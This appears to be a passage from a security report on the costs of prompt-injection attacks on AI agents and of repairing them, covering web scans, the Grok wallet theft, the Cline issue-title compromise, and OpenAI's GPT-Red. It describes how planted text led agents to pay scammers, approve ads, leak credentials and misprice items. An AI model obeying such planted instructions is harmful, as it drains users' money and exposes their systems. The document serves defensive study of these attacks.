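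That theft involved an AI tool, but no injection appears in the published accounts. The hackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly through a fake job interview, and then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more developers' machines. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was conventional. Criminals this patient can choose between injections and older methods, so an injection has to be more profitable than those methods to be worth using.

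### What people have planted on the web

Google ran a search similar to the one by Khodayari and colleagues, and Brunner, Liu and Pande described Google's search on the company's security blog in April 2026. Three security vendors, all of which sell protection against injections, have published individual cases. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in April, and Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* in July.

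Planted text shows only that somebody tried. The table separates it from evidence that an agent obeyed and evidence that a victim lost something.

| Source | Planted text | Agent that obeyed | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, with a 32% rise in malicious cases over three months | None reported | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 instances, including some from two further search services | Only in the researchers' own trials | None |
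| Unit 42 | 12 detailed cases | None confirmed | None |
| Sewani | 10 cases | None shown | None |
| Zscaler | 2 campaigns | Only in Zscaler's own tests | None |

The vendors' cases also overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani describe the same site asking for $5,000, and a site selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

#### Google's scan

Google searched monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for familiar prompt-injection phrases. Each snapshot contains two to three billion pages. Google then used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and checked the results by hand. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep agents away.

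Google classed injections as malicious if they tried to steal data or destroy files. This category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33. The category is also a poor measure of attacks made for profit, because it includes vandalism, which earns the vandal nothing, and leaves out promotion, which has an obvious commercial motive. One of the promotional texts looked to Google like the output of an automated marketing tool, so somebody may already be spreading the cost of writing such text over many websites.

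Most of the malicious text was unsophisticated. Google attributed it mainly to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and saw little use of the stronger data-theft methods researchers published in 2025.

But a search for stock phrases will mostly find crude injections, because an attack that deceives with a plausible story can do so without using any of those phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including private email. The scans are therefore good evidence that crude injections are rare on the open web, but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

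Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because their costs and benefits are changing. Injections used to be difficult, and an agent that obeyed one often couldn't carry out the malicious action reliably. Agents are now more capable, so hijacking one is worth more, and attackers can automate the work with their own agents. In the break-even condition, *v* and *p* rise while *F* and *c* fall.

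This forecast is weakest on *p*. An agent that is better at completing an injected task may also be better at ignoring it, as the falling success rates in system cards suggest. But Google is probably right that *v* will rise, since people are giving agents more access to money and code. An attacker could then profit at a lower success rate than before.

#### The vendors' cases

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using web injections in attacks, but its data show less profitable activity than this conclusion suggests. The most common aim was to make an agent produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

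The moderation cases may make the most commercial sense. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text addressed to AI systems that review advertisements. The agent needs no access to money, because it only has to approve the advertisement and the money comes from people who see it. This removes most of the difficulty with *h*, since every agent that reviews advertisements can approve them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker.

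Other texts were meant to get money directly from agents, through a donation, the purchase of $45 running shoes, or the $5,000 transfer. Sewani considers the transfer text ready for immediate use because it gives an exact amount and exact steps. But precise steps are little help to an attacker if hardly any agent can send $5,000 without its user's approval.

Sewani also writes that in all ten cases "a real-world action executes", but documents only the planted text. Some of the cases look like jokes or games. One would fill an agent's summary with the word "cows". Another asks for a secret key and mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle.

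Sewani suggests that similar wording on different sites is a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, but the most common template is only a request for random numbers. Site owners copying a well-known joke would also produce this repetition.

### The three-dollar payment scam

The first campaign Zscaler described looks more like a business. A fake software documentation site appeared in search results and presented a $3 payment as a routine purchase that would fix an error. Visitors could pay by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar sites, including the one with the running shoes.

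Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four have newer successors, though people who want a cheap agent may still use them. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money. Zscaler also deliberately set no spending limit, so the result estimates *o* for an agent with unusually generous permissions.

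A rough calculation shows how much traffic this scam might need to break even. Suppose the web addresses cost $100 in total and each payment leaves $2.50 after fees. The operator then needs 40 payments. If one visiting agent in 100 can pay without asking its user, and 4 in 26 of those obey, 40 payments take about 26,000 agent visits, which is a lot for an obscure software library.

But the operator doesn't have to recover all of this from agents, because the same page showed the same payment options to human developers. Once a scam site for people exists, adding hidden text for agents costs almost nothing, so even a few extra payments make it profitable. A scan that finds such text therefore can't show that attacking agents alone would be profitable.

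The second campaign also copied a scam that works on people. A fake site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text identifying it to agents as the genuine one. Zscaler again tested 26 models, and none accepted the fake when they were also given the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. The test that included the official site may be the most realistic, because an agent that searches for DeBank will usually find that site too.

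The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-generated entry in its public incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the two campaigns. Zscaler's report doesn't support this and identifies no victim. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks. Zscaler may have encouraged the mistake by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact".

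### A confirmed loss from an agent's wallet

Attackers have taken real money from an agent at least once. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) describes a theft in May that involved two AI systems. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet because Bankr, a payment service, created one for every X account that interacted with it. Bankr also had an agent that could move money in response to public posts.

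The attacker posted a disguised message to Grok, and Grok's public reply turned it into a plain payment instruction. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000 at the time. The transfer is visible on a public ledger, and Bankr's agent announced it.

The attacker reportedly knew beforehand that the wallet held a membership token that gave it broader permission to transfer funds. That made *h* close to 100%, because the attacker had picked an agent that could certainly pay. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software.

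Keeping the proceeds was harder. Bankr's developer reported that 80% of the funds were returned, with the rest still under discussion. The attacker may have kept the remaining 20%, worth about $31,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate doesn't say what the preparation cost, but posting on X is free, so the attack was probably profitable even after the refund. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is also AI-generated, but in this case the public record supports the loss it describes.

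### How a GitHub issue title hijacked a coding agent

The best-documented compromise began at Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant. Cline develops the assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, to save its staff some work, Cline added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to read and answer new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

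In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding the weakness and reporting it privately on 1 January. Khan tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks and got no reply beyond a ticket number.

Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project, and it worked every time. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest. A contest average can therefore be a very poor estimate of *o* for a particular agent and job.

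#### The break-in

Khan's test copy was public, and somebody found it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from GitHub's public archive. On 28 January an unknown user copied Cline's project and, twelve minutes later, opened an issue whose title contained an injection from Khan's tests. The user closed the issue within about five minutes and opened more test issues over the next few days.

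The agent had few formal permissions. It could read the project's code and reply to issues, but it also shared storage with the automated job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could use that shared storage to steal the publishing credentials. Khan later noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February.

Khan went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers download software. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

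On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Without asking the user, it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent with broad access to the machine it runs on. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system from the vendor StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline published a clean version and withdrew the altered one about eight hours after its release.

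The link between the issue title and the stolen credential is very likely but not certain. Khan called the agent the most obvious way in, and Bargury is highly confident that it was, but the attacker deleted some of the files that would have settled the question.

#### What the attacker spent and gained

The user's known costs were an account, some copied research and a few days of attempts. Bargury traces the user's activity from 26 to 31 January. Six full working days at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $4,800, and the real figure was probably much lower. Khan had already done the expensive research, so *F* was almost zero for the next person.

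Cline's openness also removed most of the other obstacles. The project's public files showed the agent's model, instructions and tools. The agent read every new issue, so the attacker didn't have to wait for a user to come across the injected text.

Nobody has reported that the attacker made any money. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested a project that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times, so a criminal who had spent the full $4,800 would have needed to make $1.20 per download to break even. Stolen passwords or cryptocurrency from a few developers' machines could easily have covered the total cost.

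#### Who was affected, and the clean-up

The number of people affected is unknown, because the 4,000 downloads include any made by automated build systems and one person may account for several. Likhith stresses how useful OpenClaw could be to an intruder, while Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the overall impact as low. Likhith's company and Endor Labs both sell protection against such attacks, so the low estimate goes against Endor Labs' commercial interest.

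The harm could have been far greater. Khan found that the exposed credentials could also publish new versions of Cline's extension for code editors, which had passed five million installations. Cline says the editor extensions were never affected. Cline replaced the extensions' credentials on 9 February, but the intruder may have had working ones for up to twelve days before that.

Cline had to remove the agent, separate its release system from the shared storage, replace its credentials twice and check every release from the seven weeks of exposure. Users had to update the tool, look for OpenClaw and remove it if they didn't want it. If each download led to 15 minutes of checking, users spent 1,000 hours in total, worth $100,000 at the same assumed $100 an hour. That is about twenty times the generous estimate of the attacker's costs, and it doesn't include Cline's own work.

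## What does it cost to repair a known injection?

Cline's clean-up closed the attacker's route into its software but did not make the model harder to hijack. The same issue title could still have worked against anyone else running the same model with similar tools and instructions.

Repairing most other software flaws removes them. A programmer corrects the faulty lines and issues a patch, which protects everyone who installs it from attacks that relied on the flaw, however the attacker words them. Some patches are incomplete, and many users install them late. But Willison (2025) gives the example of SQL injection, which programmers can fully prevent by keeping commands separate from visitors' input. If they forget to do this in one place, somebody can report the mistake, and correcting it restores full protection.

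A developer who learns of a working prompt injection can block the text, retrain the model, change the system around the model or remove one of the agent's permissions, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | Cost | What it stops | Risk to normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software patch, for comparison | Days to weeks | Programmers' time, plus installation by each user | Every attack through that flaw | Usually low |
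| Block the text | Minutes to hours | Very low | Close copies of the text | Very low for an exact match, higher for a broad filter |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Thousands of dollars for a small model, far more for a leading one | Similar attacks, and others if the training attacks are varied | Moderate, because the agent may abandon legitimate tasks |
| Change the surrounding system | Days to months | Programmers' time, and often extra computing on every task | Most injections that need the route it closes | High for tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
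| Remove a permission | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing to carry out | Every injection that needs the permission | Certain, because users lose a function |

### What each repair breaks

A filter that blocks one exact text rarely blocks anything harmless, but an attacker can get around it by rewording. Broader filters stop more attacks but raise more false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google study, tested a filter that flags text with statistically unusual wording. Google set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless material, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Even a 1% rate is high for an agent that reads many pages. If false alarms were independent, an agent reading 50 harmless pages would trigger at least one about 40% of the time.

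*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026), a study of how to retrain agents, also tested several ready-made defences against five kinds of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A detector called PromptGuard cut the success rate of three kinds to almost zero but let the other two through 20% and 31% of the time. Under attack, the agent finished 25.5% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard and 44.5% with no defence. When the detector finds an injection, it discards the whole email or page, including the part the user needed.

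Retraining can avoid that problem by teaching the model to ignore the injection and use the rest of the page. For Gemini 2.5, Google generated varied conversations containing simulated private data, then used automated attackers to produce thousands of injections that worked in those conversations. To get good training examples, Google added a warning to the prompt and kept only the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. It then trained the model on those responses.

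But retraining can also make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. When He and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, using simple methods and two existing attack collections, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9%. A developer who looked only at attack success rates would have counted all the retrained models as repaired.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, changes the system instead. One model, which never reads outside material, writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model with no tools reads that material. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, this lowered the average success rate of the five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 57.7%. Fewer tasks were completed because some can't be planned before the agent has read anything.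 Other designs are slower. MELON, which repeats the agent's work with part of the input masked, took two to three and a half times as long per task as an undefended agent.

Removing a permission is the quickest broad repair. Cline, for example, took its agent offline within 30 minutes. But the developer has to remove the permission that the attack uses. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a warning from Ariel Fogel of the security vendor Pillar Security that developers often restrict an agent to a list of approved commands, but that in some attacks the list helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed.

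### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that there is a good chance nobody will ever find a real patch for prompt injection. The argument starts from older flaws in which a computer treats data as instructions, such as SQL injection, planting code in web pages and overrunning a program's memory. Each has a repair that makes the machine enforce the difference between the two. Databases use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input. Some ARM processors protect memory by tagging each part with its purpose.

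A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text only try to add one. David C therefore advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

This argument is about guarantees, so better test results don't refute it. A model that resists 999 injections in 1,000 still has no boundary between instructions and data. But the argument applies to the model, and developers can build a boundary outside it. CaMeL's planner never receives the stranger's text, much as a database receives its command before the visitor's input. David C recommends safeguards of this general type, in which ordinary software limits the agent's actions whatever the model writes. I think CaMeL's design is as close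 to a parameterised query as anyone has come, but it rules out work that an agent can't plan in advance.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as developers add language models to most of their applications. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete repair for them to adopt.

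Willison takes a harsher view, rejecting the common reply that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worth having. He argues that if protections against SQL injection were only 99% effective, nothing that relies on an online database would be safe.

How much a 99% effective repair helps against prompt injection depends largely on what the 99% measures. If the repair randomly blocks 99 of every 100 deliveries that would have succeeded, it cuts *p*, the chance of success per exposure, a hundredfold, and a mass attacker who pays for each delivery may well lose money. If it instead stops 99 of every 100 different injections, an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the agent will search for one that still works. That injection might work as reliably as the old one did, in which case the repair has only raised the discovery cost *F*.

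### OpenAI's repair loop for Atlas

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attempt to make repair routine. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI had just replaced the agent's model because an internal search had turned up a new class of injection. The company's process runs as follows:

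1. An automated attacker looks for injections. It is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacker reads the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary.
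2. OpenAI picks out the attacks that the current agent fails to resist. In its example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against these attacks and sends it to all Atlas users.
4. Staff study the records of the attacks for weaknesses outside the model, and update the monitoring, the safety instructions that the model reads and the other safeguards.
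5. The search continues against the new version. OpenAI can also add techniques that it sees real attackers use.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders in the search because it can see reasoning that it hides from the public. Its attacker therefore learns more from each failure than a criminal's would. This attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

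OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before or after the repair, so we can't tell how much safer the new agent was. It also didn't publish what the repair cost or how long it took from discovery to release. It described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which is close to David C's view. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of sites that a task doesn't require, in effect asking them to remove permissions by hand while the loop ran. It also advised them to read the agent's requests for confirmation carefully.

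### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI gave more numbers in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger automated attacker used in training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time.

In each round, a defending model works on an ordinary task, such as web research or coding. GPT-Red may change one thing the defender reads, such as a single search result or a few minor files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. GPT-Red earns a reward if the hijack works. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

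As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine models, attacks that beat one model didn't always work on the other eight.

#### What it cost

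The training used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published run of its kind for safety, but they don't give its cost, which must have been far more than the roughly $10,000 estimated earlier for SecPO.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026), a study of similar attack methods, notes that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training. Any other company that wants an attack model this strong therefore has to pay to build its own. OpenAI has a good reason to keep GPT-Red private, since criminals could use it too.

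#### What it found

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the system with people on a replica of Gray Swan's injection contest. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human contestants had succeeded in 13%.

GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and the owner cooperated, but the new safeguards were still being tested when OpenAI published its post.

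#### What still got through

GPT-5.6 resisted injections much better than earlier OpenAI models, but its results varied a great deal with the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest replica | Under 4% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's attacks held back from training, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | None |

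The high figures in the middle row come from deliberately hard tests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole collections of tasks out of training, including all the agentic coding ones. Some apparent failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading mistakes. Still, a large share of the strongest attacks that OpenAI already knew about worked on the repaired model.

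The human attacks are the easiest test because they are old and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. The contest replica used new attacks, but they came from the system that produced the training attacks, so an attacker with different methods might do better. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training with images and with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, so those are obvious places to look for weaknesses.

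Some outside evidence supports the progress. OpenAI had been using weaker forerunners of GPT-Red since about GPT-5.2, and the automated search in *SecPO* succeeded far less often against GPT-5.5 than a similar search had against GPT-5.2, though the two models ran with different settings.

OpenAI's post also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These attacks arrive in the conversation itself and try to override higher-ranked instructions, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that text planted on a web page by a stranger will hijack an agent.

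OpenAI reports that the training left the model's ordinary abilities intact and didn't make it refuse legitimate requests, but the post gives no figures for this.

### Why more training attacks may not give wider cover

A loop like OpenAI's depends on turning successful attacks into training material. He et al. tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best repair, using two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

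The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection. They attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods that neither was trained on. Two of these were adaptive searches, with up to about 250 attempts per task. The highest hijacking rate by any method was 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

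That is 19 tasks against 11. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would be compromised in ordinary use.

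He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and with a training method in which the model copies recorded examples of good behaviour. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons. But apart from the main result, the differences were only one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were nearly the same size. The evidence that a larger collection can make a worse repair therefore rests on one comparison.

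Some of the extra resistance in the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks may also have come from getting less done. It completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks.

#### Rewordings of the same trick

The explanation that He and colleagues favour is still plausible. An attack tool is rewarded for success, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward favours reusing it on the next task. Both tools include a check meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

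Suppose attackers know ten basic tricks. Training a model on 7,000 injections that use two of them covers fewer tricks than training it on 4,000 that use five. The larger collection has more examples of each trick it includes, but examples beyond the first few hundred may add very little.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent. They grouped the descriptions into basic strategies and scored, from zero to one, how well those strategies accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds of measurement. Both tools kept collecting attacks long after their scores had levelled off.

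He and his colleagues then built a tool that earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a new strategy. Its score reached about 0.60, and it collected 8,299 injections, more than either of the others. Under the same retraining method, attacks succeeded against the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on these injections in 20% of the 40 tasks. So a large collection does no harm if it is also varied. However, nobody has checked the model that grades the strategies against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that poor coverage explains the whole gap.

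This agrees with what OpenAI found when its attacker faced a single defender. *AutoPI* (2026) makes the similar point that, as models improve, testing with a fixed set of known attacks increasingly measures how out of date the set is. But adaptive attacks aren't always the stronger test. When Google compared fixed and adaptive attacks across 24 pairings of attack and defence, the adaptive attack did at least as well in 16. The fixed attack did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the adaptive attack's search misleading feedback while leaving the model vulnerable. Developers should therefore test a repair with both.

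#### Retraining without losing ordinary tasks

The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the model learns from the attacks. The agent learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. Because the developer knows exactly which words are the injection during training, the method can reward or penalise individual pieces of the agent's output instead of giving the whole task one score. An agent that ignored the injection but gave up halfway can then learn which part it got wrong.

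| Model | Tasks hijacked, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5%, 2.5% | 40.2%, 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0%, 5.0% | 93.8%, 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5%, 10.0% | 50.5%, 49.5% |

The hijacking figures come from the stronger of two adaptive searches on the same 40 tasks. The improvements are large, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary work. But the search made at most 248 attempts per task and used a small model to write the injections. Chen and colleagues searched much harder, so their results for SecPO can't be compared directly with these. He and colleagues accept that a larger search might break more tasks. They also ran only one round of attack and repair, which can't reveal weaknesses that the retraining creates.

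### What sets the marginal cost of a repair

The cost of a repair for each attack it stops is roughly

(*R* + *m* × *d* + *L*) / *B*

- *R* is the cost of developing the repair.
- *m* is the number of products and model versions that need it.
- *d* is the cost of testing and installing it in each one.
- *L* is the value of the normal work it prevents.
- *B* is the number of different attacks it stops.

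In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $10,000 on retraining and $5,000 on installing the result in each of four products, for a total of $30,000, with no loss of normal work. If the training stops 100 different attacks, each attack costs $300 to stop. If the training material was thousands of rewordings of only three attacks, each of the three costs $10,000 to stop. Rewordings shouldn't count separately in *B*, because an attacker can produce them for almost nothing.

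A cheap repair can therefore be poor value. Blocking one text might cost $50, but then *B* is at most one. Removing the agent's ability to send email stops every injection that relies on it, including undiscovered ones, and the main cost is *L*.

Once a company has built something like GPT-Red, adding one more injection to the next scheduled training run probably costs very little. Most of the expense is in what the company built beforehand. Waiting for that run leaves users exposed, but an urgent release needs its own round of testing.

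The number of versions, *m*, is low when a vendor runs the model on its own computers, as OpenAI does for Atlas, because the vendor can replace the agent for everybody without asking them to install anything. But even one company may have several versions in use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Older models are also easier targets. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on a range of models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier models in the GPT-5 series. A business that stays on an old model to avoid retesting its software also keeps that model's weaknesses.

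A new version of a system can also omit an earlier repair, as happened with Bankr's rule against acting on Grok's replies. Companies also have to train each new model to resist injections, so OpenAI has included automated attacks in the training of successive releases.

Open models are the hardest to reach with a repair. He et al. had to retrain each of their models separately, and a developer who publishes a repaired version can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Each of those users has to hear about the repair, test the new version with their own tools and decide to switch.

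## Can defenders stop an attack campaign once it has begun?

Retraining a model takes days at best, and some injections get past every repair. A company that runs agents for millions of people can also watch for attacks while the agents are in use and block them for everyone. In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had "prioritized rapid response systems" to identify and block attack campaigns as it became aware of them (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI also gave Fortune this statement as its comment on the risks of Atlas (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

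Stuckey didn't explain how the blocking works, but Gavish (2026) describes a similar system at Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Central settings control which tools the assistant may use together, how it treats web links and when it must ask the user to confirm an action. Staff can change these settings, or block a text pattern, faster than they can retrain a model.

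### How detection time changes the attacker's return

Campaign blocking reduces *N*, the number of agents an injection reaches, so the attacker spreads the cost of discovering the injection over fewer victims. It doesn't make the injection harder for the attacker to find.

In the invented example from the first section, an attacker spends $1,000 to find an injection and one cent on each delivery. The injection works 1% of the time, and each success earns the attacker $5 and costs the victim $50. Suppose 5,000 agents read it every hour until the provider blocks it.

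| Time until the block | Agents reached | Successes | Discovery cost per success | Attacker's profit | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 50 | $20 | −$800 | $2,500 |
| 5 hours | 25,000 | 250 | $4 | $0 | $12,500 |
| 10 hours | 50,000 | 500 | $2 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| 20 hours | 100,000 | 1,000 | $1 | $3,000 | $50,000 |

The attacker still needs 25,000 deliveries to break even, which takes five hours at this rate. If *r* is the number of agents reached per hour, the provider has

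*F* / (*r* × (*p* × *v* − *c*)) hours

to block the attack before it becomes profitable. Training that doubles *F* also doubles this time.

The attacker does worse if they have to pay for every delivery at the start. Suppose they send 100,000 emails at once for $1,000, and agents open them gradually. If defenders block the attack after agents have opened 25,000, the attacker has earned $1,250 and spent $2,000 in total.

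Monitoring doesn't have to be very good to stop this attack. If it detected only one in 100 successes, defenders would discover the campaign after two hours on average, which leaves three hours to write and install a block. Defenders could also learn from the agents that read the text and ignored it, which outnumber the successes 99 to 1.

Phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving up their passwords, gives some idea of how long detection takes. Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company to trace 4.8 million victims' visits to phishing pages over a year (*Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020). The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security organisations detected it after nine hours, but browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak, and nearly 38% of victims' visits came after detection. In the invented example, a block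 after 16 hours would leave the attacker a $2,200 profit.

Averages can also be misleading, because a provider could block most campaigns within an hour and still miss the few that do most of the harm. Oest and colleagues found that the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of victims, and that some sites stayed online for up to nine months.

A provider of AI agents should be able to act faster than defenders against phishing. Many phishing sites show a harmless page to the programs that check for them, and whoever detects a site still has to get the warning into people's browsers. OpenAI can examine the text that its own agent received and block it directly. But the response can still be slow even when detection is quick. Cline, for example, took hours to withdraw the altered version of its tool after a monitoring system flagged it.

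### Is blocking one more prompt worthwhile?

Willison liked Stuckey's point that OpenAI can look for new attack patterns across all its users, so a successful attack should work only briefly. But he noted that the attack still harms its first victims.

In a harsher commentary with the same title, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, another security researcher called quick blocking "nice but irrelevant" because attackers can automatically generate an endless supply of working injections. The researcher agreed with Stuckey that prompt injections resemble computer viruses, but expected lists of bad prompts to fail just as antivirus lists had.

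The researcher took Stuckey to mean quick responses to bug reports. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published two weeks later, describes a broader approach, with automated monitors that look for attacks and that staff can update quickly. By December, Stuckey was also talking about "rapid response loops" (Fortune, 2025), which include the retraining described earlier.

The two commentators agreed more about the other protections in Stuckey's statement. Both liked logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, though the harsher critic doubted that people would choose it. Stuckey also described Watch Mode, which is meant to pause the agent on a sensitive site if the user looks at something else. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent did not pause.

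#### Mass attacks

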